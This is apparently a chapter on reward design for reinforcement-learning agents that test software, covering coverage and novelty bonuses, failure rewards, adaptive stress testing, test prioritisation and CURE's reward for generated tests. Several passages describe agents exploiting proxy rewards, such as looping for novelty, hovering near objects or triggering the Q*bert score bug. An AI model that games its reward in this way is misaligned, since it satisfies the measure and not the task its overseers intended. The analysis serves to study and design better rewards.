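*Reward Augmentation in Reinforcement Learning for Testing Distributed Systems* (Borgarelli, Enea and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme of this kind to test programs that run on several servers. The servers must agree on a shared log of entries even when some crash or lose contact. The agent decides which servers can exchange messages and when to crash or restart one. If it were rewarded only for finding bugs, it would earn no reward in most runs and would be back to choosing at random. So it earns a bonus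 of $1/k$ the $k$-th time it takes a given action in a given state.

They also change how the agent values the future. Instead of adding the immediate reward to the discounted future value, their algorithm, BonusMaxRL, takes whichever is larger:

$$\text{target for } Q(s,a) = \max\left(r,\; \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent might choose between two routes of three steps each. Every step on the first route earns a reward of 0.5. On the second, the first two steps are familiar and earn 0.01 each, and the third reaches something new and earns 1. The discounted rewards add up to 1.36 for the first route and 0.83 for the second. Their maximums are 0.5 and 0.81, so an agent that uses the maximum heads for the new state. This rule would also fix the toggling example without changing the reward, because a loop's value could never exceed the reward for its best single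 step, which is 1, while the form's value would be 3.28. Borgarelli and colleagues concede that the rule can miss the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, where small rewards along the way matter. They argue that ignoring those rewards suits testing, where the aim is to reach new states.

An explorer may still spend its whole budget near the start. Borgarelli and colleagues therefore let the developer supply waypoints, which are conditions that mark progress towards an interesting situation, such as "a leader exists". The agent keeps a separate table of values for each waypoint and receives an extra reward of 2 for moving on to a later one. If it then reaches the target in the same run, it receives another bonus, discounted by distance.

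In one experiment, the target was a state where two servers' lists of committed entries differ in length by three. With one intermediate waypoint, a difference of one entry between two logs, the agent found about 18,300 distinct states after reaching the target, compared with 264 when it had the target alone. The guided agent explored significantly more states than every unguided method on 20 of 26 targets. It tended to do worse when the target was easy to reach without guidance. For the target "a server has reached term 3" (a term is a numbered round of leader election), it explored 15,934 states on average, compared with 17,214 for the best unguided method.

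### Adverts, clocks and other endless novelty

A first-visit reward prevents an agent from being rewarded twice for the same screen, but it doesn't help if every screen counts as new. If two screens count as different whenever any of their text differs, a clock or an advert that changes every few seconds turns one screen into an endless series of new ones. If each step brings a new advert and a reward of 1, waiting has a value of 10, as toggling did, and the agent again chooses waiting over the form.

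Scrolling causes a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues note that treating each position of a scrolled list as a separate page would create an unlimited number of fake new controls. DinoDroid merges controls with the same text within the same activity and rewards code coverage, so redrawing a list earns no reward unless new code runs. Stoat records only whether a list is empty, which avoids the problem but discards list items that might open something important. ARES gives rewards by activity, so a changing advert earns nothing, and if the agent taps the advert and lands in a browser, it receives a penalty of 100.

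Borgarelli and colleagues had the same problem in a system without screens. Servers using the Raft protocol start a new term whenever they lose their leader. If the state description includes the term number, a cluster that only holds elections produces new states forever, so they cap the number. Leaving out too much is also harmful. If the state omits which server is leader, the agent cannot learn that entries get committed only when there is a leader. They also deliberately add a counter that makes up to five steps in which nothing changes look like different states, because some protocols need several quiet steps before anything happens.

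Curiosity rewards, which are often given for observations that the agent predicts badly, have an especially well-known version of this weakness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a 3D maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. The agent kept getting rewards for the unpredictable pictures, and it learned to find its way out much more slowly. Curiosity rewards are still attractive for testing games, where a large map can hide faults in places that few players visit. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for novelty, and the agents learned the difficult movements needed to reach different parts of a 3D game map.

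### Paying more for rarely reached code

Rewarding inputs for how much code they cover can favor inputs that reach nothing new. Earlier learning-based fuzzers rewarded an input with the amount of code it covered divided by all the code covered so far. Suppose 1,000 edges (jumps from one block of code to another) are known. An input that runs 600 of them and finds no new ones gets a reward of 0.6. An input that runs 50 edges, ten of them new, gets 50/1,010, or about 0.05, which is about a twelfth of the first input's reward.

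Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024), in *CovRL*, replaced this with a reward that depends on rarity. Their fuzzer, CovRL-Fuzz, hides parts of a JavaScript program and has a language model fill the gaps, then runs the result in a JavaScript engine. A syntax error earns −1 and a semantic error, such as a reference to an undefined variable, earns −0.5. A valid program earns a score that starts from a weight for each edge $i$ it reaches,

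$$w_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}} \log \frac{N}{1 + d_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of saved inputs that have reached the edge, $N$ is the number of distinct edges found so far and $M$ is the size of the coverage map. With $N = 1000$, an edge that nine inputs have reached weighs over six times as much as one that 499 have reached. The program's total $S$ counts each edge once, so a program cannot earn more by repeating `a=1;`. Eom and colleagues then take the logarithm of $S$ and squash it with a sigmoid function, which simplifies to

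$$R = \frac{S}{1+S} \text{ if } S > 1, \text{ and } 0.5 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This reward favors validity over discovery. Turning a syntax error into any valid program raises the reward by at least 1.5, while turning an unoriginal valid program into the most original one possible raises it by less than 0.5. On its own, it would encourage a model to write trivial, error-free programs. CovRL-Fuzz avoids much of that risk by training only on inputs that reached new code, which excludes unoriginal programs.

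Producing valid test programs seems to be of little use if they don't reach new code. When Eom and colleagues put language models without this training into a standard coverage-guided fuzzer, the models made fewer errors than random mutation, but some of the resulting fuzzers covered 12–16% less of V8, the engine in Google's Chrome browser. They suspect that the models kept predicting ordinary code. After training on the new reward, CovRL-Fuzz reached 78,729 edges of V8 in 24 hours, averaged over five runs. A fuzzer that replaces tokens at random reached 42,303, and the best rival, COMFORT, which also uses a language model, reached 46,522. On another engine, ChakraCore, the lead over the best rival was only about 8%. The 24 hours included CovRL-Fuzz's training time, but it also used three graphics cards, which random mutation doesn't need.

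### Comparisons with random testing

Random testing takes little compute and is hard to beat, so it is the natural baseline for judging whether an agent learned anything useful from its reward. Groce compared random testing with a reinforcement learning agent on 15 Java container classes, with budgets of 30 seconds, 30 minutes and an hour. Both methods made tests of 200 calls with whole numbers from a range of 20. Nearly all the suites reached the same excellent statement and branch coverage, so the comparison used paths, shapes and predicate coverage, which records combinations of conditions. The agent received no reward for predicate coverage, so this measure helped check whether it was doing more than collecting reward.

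Random testing did best on a wide range of classes, and generally won at 30 seconds, before the agent had time to learn much. The agent did well on several heaps, which need complicated sequences of calls, but the results were erratic. After 30 minutes on the class FibHeap, the agent led with 24,584 paths, 16,506 more than the next method. On another class, FibonacciHeap, random testing led with 18,522 paths, 14,659 more than the next method. Every ranking held across five random seeds, so the rankings within a class were not due to luck. Groce concluded that neither method dominates and that a tester with enough time should use both.

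Later studies on phone apps and distributed systems report clearer wins on coverage:

| Agent and random baseline | Budget | Coverage, agent against random | Distinct faults, agent against random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARES against Monkey, 68 apps | 1 hour, 10 runs | 54.2% against 43.9% | 171 against 51 |
| DinoDroid against Monkey, 64 apps | 1 hour, 3 runs | 48.9%, reported as 22.8% more | 269 against 73 |
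| BonusMaxRL against random actions, 3 systems | 8 hours or 10,000 episodes, at least 10 runs | 16% to 198% more states | 10 against 11 |

Monkey, Google's random tester for Android, is a weak baseline because it sends events to screen coordinates, and many of them hit nothing. Romdhana and colleagues also compared ARES, on 41 apps, with a better random tester they wrote, which chooses only among actions available on the current screen. ARES's best learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, covered 1.8 percentage points more code than this tester on the smallest apps, 3.8 more on medium ones and 5.2 more on the largest. It caused 102 unique crashes, compared with the random tester's 73. Plain Q-learning with the same reward caused only 43, so the reward alone doesn't explain ARES's success.

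DinoDroid sends a random system event, such as a screen rotation or a phone call, at every tenth step. With those events switched off, it found 130 bugs and Monkey found 72. DinoDroid also had the advantage of training on 32 other apps before its hour began, which Monkey cannot do. But it needed about 1.43 seconds per action, or roughly 2,500 actions in an hour, while Monkey's settings allowed up to 18,000. If both tools had been given the same number of actions instead of the same amount of time, DinoDroid's lead in faults would probably have been larger.

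### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

BonusMaxRL covered more states than random testing on all three systems but found one fewer bug. Software testing researchers have long disagreed about whether higher coverage should lead to finding more bugs.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many mutants each suite killed. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and mutants killed was low to moderate. Much of the apparent value of coverage came from suite size, because larger suites tend to cover more code and kill more mutants.

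Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, disputed the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They argue that suite size is not a confounding variable to hold fixed. Testers who aim for higher coverage normally get there by adding tests, so comparing only suites of equal size removes much of the effect that coverage has in practice. That objection is fair if the question is whether a developer should write tests until coverage is high. For an explorer with a fixed number of steps, the equal-size comparison is closer to what matters, since the reward changes which actions the agent takes, not how many it can take.

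The evidence for fuzzing is more favourable, within limits. Eom and colleagues cite a finding that 1% more coverage goes with a 0.92% higher chance of discovering bugs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree strongly with ranking them by bugs found. Both findings can hold because a fuzzer that reaches little code will find few bugs, while two fuzzers that reach a lot of code may still differ in how many bugs they find for other reasons.

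Learning agents that cover more code don't always find more bugs either. In the DinoDroid study, Monkey had the lowest coverage of the six tools. With system events off, it still found 72 bugs, more than Sapienz (59), QBE (52) and Q-testing (47), which all covered more code. QBE and Q-testing both use reinforcement learning, and Q-testing is rewarded for reaching screens that differ from those it has recorded. When Romdhana and colleagues compared ARES with Q-testing on ten apps, ARES covered 64.3% of the code and Q-testing 52.5%, but ARES caused 17 unique crashes and Q-testing 16.

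Borgarelli and colleagues give the clearest example of reaching more states without finding more bugs. An older method that penalises the agent more each time it returns to a state reached more states than random testing on all three systems, and more than BonusMaxRL on two of them, but it found only seven bugs while random testing found 11. Several of these bugs turned up only once in several trials, so a difference of one or two could be chance. The agent with waypoints found 13, the most of any method, but Borgarelli and colleagues ran it with many different targets and reported the best target for each bug, so it had more attempts than the other methods.

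The leap-year function may show one reason why random testing remains competitive. If the faulty version has 200 in place of 400 and the explorer has a perfect oracle, the years 2024, 2023, 1900 and 2000 still earn all six coverage points, and the oracle finds no errors. After that, no year earns any more points, so the explorer has no reason to prefer 2200, the only year from 1900 to 2299 on which the function fails. A tester drawing years at random from that range would need 400 tries on average to find it.

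## Rewards for making a program fail

An explorer earns a failure reward when the program crashes or breaks a written requirement, or when the car hits something in a driving simulator. On the faulty leap-year function, only the input 2200 would earn this reward, so the reward would rise only when the tester learned of a fault.

A reward for making the program fail is a much closer proxy than coverage for what testers want, but it is sparse, meaning that it is almost always zero. Suppose a crash requires six particular taps in a row and every screen offers ten controls. A random sequence of six taps causes the crash one time in a million. Until the agent finds its first crash, every action has an estimated value of 0, so it can only choose at random. Designers therefore give partial credit for getting closer to a failure. Most of the trouble with failure rewards comes from how they define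 "closer" and "failure".

### Turning a written requirement into a graded reward

A crash needs no specification, but many faults never crash anything. Koroglu and Sen (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Test Generation for Android GUI Applications using Formal Specifications*, let the developer describe the behaviour to look for in linear temporal logic, which adds notions such as "next" and "until" to ordinary true-or-false statements. Their tool, FARLEAD-Android, operates the app until it finds a sequence of actions that satisfies the formula. For a chess app called ChessWalk, one formula covers opening the "About" screen and coming back:

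$$\bigcirc\,(p \;\mathcal{U}\; (q \wedge \bigcirc\,(q \;\mathcal{U}\; p)))$$

Here $p$ is true on the main screen, $q$ is true on the About screen, $\bigcirc$ means "from the next state on", $\mathcal{U}$ means "until" and $\wedge$ means "and". In words, the main screen stays until the About screen appears, and the About screen then stays until the main screen returns.

After each action, the tool replaces the current formula $\phi_k$ with a formula $\phi_{k+1}$ that describes only what still has to happen. If $N(\phi)$ is the number of basic statements in a formula, counting repeats, the reward is

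$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_{k+1} \text{ is true} \\ -1 & \text{if } \phi_{k+1} \text{ is false} \\ \dfrac{|N(\phi_{k+1}) - N(\phi_k)|}{N(\phi_{k+1}) + N(\phi_k)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The ChessWalk formula starts with four statements. Launching the app on its main screen leaves all four, so the reward is 0. Opening the About screen leaves only $q \;\mathcal{U}\; p$, which has two statements, and earns 2/6, or 0.33. Returning to the main screen then makes the formula true and earns 1, while leaving the app makes it false and earns −1. In Koroglu and Sen's example, the agent left the app in its first run without finding the About screen. In the second run, it opened that screen and then left the app. Because it had earned 0.33 for opening the About screen, it did so again in the third run, then pressed "back" and finished.

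Because of the absolute value, any change in the formula earns a reward, even one that adds work. For example, a formula might require that whenever a dialog opens, it must later close. Opening the dialog adds an obligation, which raises the count from two to three and earns 0.2. Closing it returns the count to two and earns another 0.2, so an agent could open and close the dialog until the run ended. An agent would have little opportunity to do this with Koroglu and Sen's own formulas, because these describe short tasks with a definite end and the runs last at most six actions.

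The evaluation of FARLEAD-Android used nine specifications on two apps. Each tool ran 100 times, with up to 500 attempts per run, and a specification counted as met if the tool satisfied it even once. Random exploration met six and Monkey met three. FARLEAD-Android met all seven that can be written by referring only to what the device shows, and all nine when the formulas also named kinds of action, such as a click. But a detailed formula contains much of the answer. The most detailed ChessWalk formula requires a click on a control labelled "About" followed by "back", which leaves the agent little to learn.

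Satisfying a formula counts as a failure of the app only if the formula describes a fault. Some of the nine formulas do, such as those for the device's screen switching off when the app should keep it on, or a second chess game starting with the moves of the first. Somebody had to know about those faults before writing the formulas. Others describe correct behaviour, such as the visit to the About screen. For these, a reward of 1 shows that the feature works at least once, and 500 attempts without that reward could mean that the app has a fault or that the agent never found the button.

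### Adaptive stress testing

Driving and flight software presents the opposite difficulty, since in a simulator failures are often easy to cause. An oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most likely failure rather than for any failure. Their agent controls the surroundings of the system under test, and each step of a run goes as follows:

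1. The agent chooses a disturbance $x$, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a sensor reading.
2. The simulator applies it, and the car or aircraft responds.
3. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state $s$, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run has come to one.
4. The agent receives its reward and adjusts its choices.

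The reward is

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance, for instance the smallest gap between two aircraft. The logarithm of a disturbance's probability is negative, and more so for less likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is the most likely. The discount factor is 1, because discounting would give later disturbances less weight.

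The size of the bonus matters. Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian, each run has ten disturbances, and ordinary walking has a probability of 0.5 at each step.

| Run | Sum of logarithms | Total if $R_E = 0$ | Total if $R_E = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walking, car misses by 2 metres | −6.93 | −8.93 | −8.93 |
| Collision after ten slightly odd steps (0.3 each) | −12.04 | −12.04 | −2.04 |
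| Collision after nine ordinary steps and a lunge (0.001) | −13.15 | −13.15 | −3.15 |

With no bonus, the agent earns the most reward from an uneventful walk. With a bonus of 10, either collision earns more than the miss, and the odd walk earns more than the lunge because that collision is about three times as likely. Lee and colleagues therefore require a large gap between $R_E$ and $-d$. The miss distance is included to make up for sparse rewards. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that it leads the agent to move the pedestrian near the car early in training, so the agent finds collisions sooner.

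Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The agent influenced how pilots flew when no instruction was active. It found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison at equal computing time, random simulation found none.

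The failures included a real weakness in coordination. Three aircraft sent each other conflicting messages, all received the same instruction, and so closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Many other failures depended on unusual flying. In some, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one accelerated vertically towards the other, too late for any instruction to help. Lee and colleagues considered these cases even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots get an early traffic alert that the simulator left out. The agent's estimate of how likely a failure is depends on the model of the disturbances, so an error in that model can mislead the agent as easily as an error in the reward.

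### Collisions that no car could avoid

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a self-driving car with noisy sensors that approaches a pedestrian crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) then showed what kind of failures an agent finds with the usual reward. In all 25 failures collected from a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it. A pedestrian coming within half a metre of the car counted as a failure, so a pedestrian could cause one alone. These failures earned a high reward because walking is a likely disturbance and the distance penalty favours bringing the pedestrian and the car together, but engineers could not use them.

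Corso and colleagues' main remedy was to reward only failures for which the car is to blame. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance between road users and a proper response when the distance becomes too short, such as braking at a minimum rate. Under these rules, they classified the car's behaviour at every step as proper or improper. A collision earns the full reward only if the share of improper steps exceeds a chosen threshold. That share also replaces the distance in the penalty for runs that end without such a collision. The printed formula subtracts this share, which would favour runs in which the car behaves well, but their explanation implies they meant the opposite.

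They trained an agent on each reward in a scene with one pedestrian and sampled 1,000 runs from each agent. Under the usual reward, the car was not at fault in the most common kind of collision, such as a pedestrian walking into its side as it passed. Under the new reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, it did not stop for a pedestrian who stepped out in front of it.

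Sensor noise caused that last collision, and the agent controls the noise. Under the rules, the car is at fault for not braking, but they do not establish whether a better car would have coped with such readings. If the noise is realistic, the collision reveals a serious weakness in the driving software. Otherwise, the agent caused the collision by depriving the car of usable sensor data, and the car should not be held at fault.

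Comparing two systems is another way to exclude hopeless situations, besides rules about blame. Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, the older system it was meant to replace. The agent earned a bonus when ACAS X failed and lost the same amount when TCAS failed. Of 2,700 encounters, ten led to near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS avoided. With the roles reversed, the agent found 22 near collisions with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Each of these failures was avoidable in the sense that the other system avoided it from the same starting position. However, the agent earns no bonus for finding a weakness that both systems share.

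Besides the unavoidable failures, Corso and colleagues complained that all 25 failures were essentially the same. In a separate experiment, they gave a larger reward for failures whose paths differed from those already found. The agent then found 15 cases of a pedestrian approaching a car, four in which the car came too close to a pedestrian, and six in which the second car came too close to the first. They left combining this reward with the blame-based one to future work.

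### A driving result that depended on how collisions were counted

The reliability of a failure reward depends on the detector that identifies failures, and so does the reliability of any comparison between testing methods. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq et al., 2022) introduced a method called MORLOT and tested it on TransFuser, a neural network that was then the highest-ranked driving system for the CARLA simulator. It reported that MORLOT made TransFuser violate more safety requirements in the same time than random testing and search-based methods did. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola et al., 2024) repeated the experiment and found that MORLOT had no advantage over random testing.

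MORLOT controls the weather, a pedestrian and a vehicle in front of the car being tested. It tries to make the car break six requirements, such as staying in its lane, not hitting the vehicle in front and obeying traffic rules. For a collision requirement, the agent earns 1 divided by the remaining distance at each step, and 1,000,000 for a violation. The agent keeps a separate table of values for each requirement. At each step, it chooses its action from the table for the unbroken requirement that earned the highest reward at the previous step.

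The published code contained a setting, at first undocumented, that determined how a run detected violations. Under the default, the random tester relied on the distances that the simulator reported between objects. In most collisions, the distance came close to zero without reaching it, so the collision went uncounted. MORLOT's runs did not have this problem, because its code set the distance to the threshold whenever the simulator's sensors registered a violation. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing both ways, with 20 four-hour sessions for each method on each of three routes. The average numbers of violations per session were:

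| Route | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

These totals agree with the counts for the six separate requirements. On the left turn, random testing caused an average of 9.20 collisions with the vehicle in front when the sensors were on, and apparently none without them. With distances only, the results matched those of the original study. With the sensors on, random testing and MORLOT did not differ statistically significantly on any route in how many requirements they broke or how quickly they broke them.

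Giamattei and colleagues traced MORLOT's failure to learn to its table and its reward. A state consists of 19 numbers, including positions and speeds, and the code treats any difference in any of them as a new state. The table therefore grew almost in step with the number of actions, and the agent rarely met a state it had learned anything about. Once the agent had broken the easy requirements, it usually tried to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs, because its distance reward for these was among the highest. It spent the rest of its time near these objects, but neither MORLOT nor random testing ever made the car hit one.

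### Getting closer without colliding

To test reinforcement learning more fairly, Giamattei and colleagues kept only the requirement about the vehicle in front and replaced the table with a deep Q-network, which can treat similar states alike. On the straight route and the right turn, the new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. Q-learning with a table remained indistinguishable from random testing, so dropping the other five requirements wasn't enough by itself.

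The paper's text and table give different figures for how fast each method accumulated collisions. For the deep Q-network on the straight route, the text gives a score of 54% and the table gives 0.38. Both sets of figures rank the deep Q-network ahead of random testing on the straight route and the right turn, and behind it on the left turn. The difference on the straight route was not significant. The doubled collision counts come from a separate analysis, in which both improvements were significant.

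On the left turn, the deep Q-network caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing, even though it was getting better at earning its reward. The agent received a reward for closeness at every step, so it learned to steer the vehicle in front so that it moved back towards the car, and the average distance between the two fell. This eventually led to a crash on the right turn, but usually not on the left, where the agent kept receiving the distance reward. The collision bonus of 1,000,000 was far larger than the distance reward of at most about 100 per step, but the agent received it too rarely to learn from it.

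Random testing did well on that route because it seldom steered the vehicle in front around the bend. Only four of the 17 actions move or steer that vehicle, and they tend to cancel out when chosen at random, so it usually carried straight on into an obstacle at the start of the bend. It came to rest partly in the car's lane, and TransFuser ran into it. Vehicles stopped partly in the lane caused the collisions on all three routes. On the straight route and the right turn, the deep Q-network's extra collisions came mostly from driving the vehicle into obstacles beside the road. The network had learned to reproduce one weakness more often, which is less valuable than the doubled collision count suggests.

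### Paying for tests that fail

Repetition is a larger risk when an agent chooses among existing tests. Many companies use continuous integration, in which developers merge their changes frequently and run tests on each new version. They often have too little time to run every test, so they have to choose which to run first. *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (Spieker, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2017) introduces an agent called RETECS that makes this choice. It assigns each test a priority based on the test's approximate duration, the time of its last run and its last four results. The tests with the highest priorities then run until they have used half the time the full suite would need.

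Spieker and colleagues compared three rewards. Suppose four tests run and, in order, pass, fail, pass and fail:

| Test | Failure count | Test case failure | Time-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, passes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second, fails | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third, passes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth, fails | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The failure count reward gives every test, including those that did not run, the total number of failures. If two tests fail, a test that would also have failed but was left out because of its low priority still earns 2, which encourages the agent to leave it out again. The test case failure reward is based on each test's own result. The time-ranked reward starts from the total number of failures and deducts one point from a passing test for each failing test scheduled after it.

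Spieker and colleagues replayed test records from ABB Robotics and Google. A neural network trained on the test case failure reward did best overall, while neither kind of agent learned well from the failure count. On one of the ABB data sets, the network needed about 60 rounds of testing, or two months of daily runs, to match or beat simple rules such as running recently failed tests first. *Reinforcement Learning for Test Case Prioritization* (2020) tried the same combination of network and reward on data from a financial system, and it needed around 90 commits to catch up with fixed rules.

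But a failed test is not the same as a new fault. Some tests are flaky, which means that they pass or fail on the same code, for instance because a network connection is slow. Others fail every time because of a known fault that nobody has repaired. Consider one test of each kind, and a third that catches a new fault in every twentieth round, which developers then repair before the next:

| Test | Average reward per round, 1 for each failure | Average reward per round, 1 for each change from pass to fail |
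|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 1.00 | 0 |
| Flaky, fails 30% of the time at random | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Catches a new fault every 20 rounds | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A reward for failures ranks the useful test last. Rewarding a failure only if the test passed last time removes the incentive to run the permanently failing test, but the flaky test still receives about four times as much reward as the useful one. To fix that, the tester would have to rerun each failed test on the same code, which uses some of the time that prioritisation is meant to save.

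RETECS's results don't show whether it came to favour such tests. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that one fault can fail several tests, but they count failed tests because their data do not link failures to faults. Their evaluation score also counts failed tests, so an agent that ran the same broken tests first every day would look successful. They report that the network's performance declined steadily on one of the ABB data sets, which they attribute to misleading feedback from the reward. This decline is not good evidence of a preference for permanently failing tests, because such a preference would tend to keep the score high. The concern about the reward is sound, but testing it would require records of which failures led developers to a fault.

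### Bugs in the game and bugs in the reward

Agents that cheat at a game can help testers find its flaws. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2020) let testers at Electronic Arts define a reward and trained agents to pursue it in the company's test framework. They report that this increased test coverage and revealed exploits, which are flaws that give a player an unintended advantage. They also used the agents to measure how difficult a map was and to detect problems common in first-person shooters.

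An agent's cheating helps the tester if it exploits a flaw in the game rather than in the reward. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a flag behind a wall. If it walks through a part of the wall that should be solid, it has found a bug that players could also use. But if the tester adds partial credit at every step, equal to 1 divided by the distance to the flag, the agent may stand against the wall at the point nearest the flag and collect credit until time runs out. The wall has then worked, and the tester has learned nothing about the game from the run. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can ask whether a person who made the same moves, without access to the agent's reward, would also get something the game's designers did not intend.

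In a well-known case from 2018, an agent exposed a flaw in the Atari game Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter had trained agents to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered copies of a neural network and moves towards those that score well. One agent completed the first level of Q*bert and then jumped about seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the cubes blink and kept adding points. Anybody with a joystick could in principle have done the same, so the flaw was in the program.

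The agent's reward was the game's own score, however, so a researcher who wanted a skilled player would call the same behaviour gaming. Under the formal definition, whether it is gaming depends on the true reward. If the true reward is skill at the game as its designers intended it, setting off the blinking cubes raises only the proxy. If it is the number of faults found, setting them off raises both the first time and only the proxy after that. DinoDroid accounts for this by rewarding a crash only when its error message is new. An agent rewarded by the score gains from setting off the blinking cubes in each later game, and it will not find faults in the second level.

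## Rewards for tests that separate right programs from wrong ones

An explorer can earn a reward for making a program fail, but the same reward would be useless for a test writer, which supplies the expected result and can make a correct program fail by supplying a wrong one. For example, every correct program fails a test that expects `is_leap(2024)` to return false. Rewarding tests that correct programs pass is no better, because nearly any program, including `return True`, passes a test that expects true for 2024.

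A discrimination reward combines the two demands by favoring tests that pass correct programs and fail wrong ones. To compute it, the developer needs programs of both kinds and a way to tell them apart. Mutants can serve as the wrong programs, but the systems below mostly use programs that language models wrote while trying to solve the task, which contain the mistakes such models make.

### Picking a program by counting the tests it passes

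Developers often use generated tests to choose among several attempts at the same task. A model writes, say, 16 programs and 16 tests, and the developer keeps the program that passes the most tests. Wang and colleagues, who built the CURE training method, worked out when this procedure prefers a correct program to a wrong one. Their answer depends on three probabilities:

- $p_u$, the probability that a generated test is right
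- $p_{01}$, the probability that a wrong program passes a right test
- $p_{00}$, the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test

They assume that a correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Each new test then increases the correct program's lead by one if the test is right and the wrong program fails it, which has probability $p_u(1-p_{01})$. It reduces the lead by one if the test is wrong and the wrong program passes it, which has probability $(1-p_u)p_{00}$. Otherwise the two programs tie. The average change in the lead per test is therefore

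$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)p_{00}.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the correct program wins with probability at least $1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$, which approaches 1 as the number of tests $m$ grows. If $\mu$ is negative, its probability of winning approaches 0, so adding tests makes the choice worse.

Suppose 60% of the tests are right, and wrong programs pass 40% of the right tests and 10% of the wrong ones. Then $\mu = 0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.32$. With 16 tests, the formula guarantees only a 19% chance that the correct program wins, but a direct calculation from the same figures gives about 98%. Because the guarantee is so loose, it is mainly useful for showing that fewer tests are needed when $\mu$ is larger.

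Wang and colleagues expect trouble when the tests are inaccurate, the task is ambiguous or the output is binary. The leap-year function has a binary output, so a program that gets 1900 wrong is certain to pass a test that gets 1900 wrong. If only 30% of tests were right, and wrong programs passed 60% of the right tests and 50% of the wrong tests, $\mu$ would be −0.23.

The theorem also treats the tests as independent, and its probabilities can hide differences between wrong programs. Tests with a high average $\mu$ may still be almost useless for catching the function with 200 in place of 400, which gives wrong answers only for years like 2200.

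### CURE's reward for a single test

CURE uses an estimate of $\mu$ as the reward for each test. For every training task, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. Each test consists of one input and its expected output. The developer runs every program on every generated test and on the ground-truth tests that came with the task. The results form an execution matrix, with a row for each program and a column for each test. A program counts as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests.

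The reward for a generated test $t$ is then

$$R(t) = \begin{cases} \text{number of wrong programs that fail } t & \text{if every correct program passes } t \\ -(\text{number of wrong programs that pass } t) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This follows Wang and colleagues' explanation in words. Their printed formula multiplies over all the programs, including the wrong ones, so no test could earn a positive reward.

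Suppose the model writes four leap-year programs:

- S1 is the correct function
- S2 is `y%4==0`
- S3 is `y%4==0 and y%100!=0`
- S4 always returns true

The ground-truth tests are 2024 true, 2023 false, 1900 false and 2000 true, and only S1 passes them all. Four generated tests earn these rewards:

| Generated test | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | CURE's reward | 1 if all correct programs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
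| 2024 true | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 | 1 |
| 1900 false | pass | fail | pass | fail | +2 | 1 |
| 1900 true (wrong) | fail | pass | fail | pass | −2 | 0 |
| 2000 true | pass | pass | fail | pass | +1 | 1 |

The simpler reward in the last column gives the trivial test for 2024 the same score as the two useful tests. After GRPO-style normalisation, all three get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the trivial test as strongly as the useful ones. Under CURE's reward, the trivial test gets an advantage of −0.17, while the test expecting false for 1900 gets +1.18 and the test expecting true for 2000 gets +0.51.

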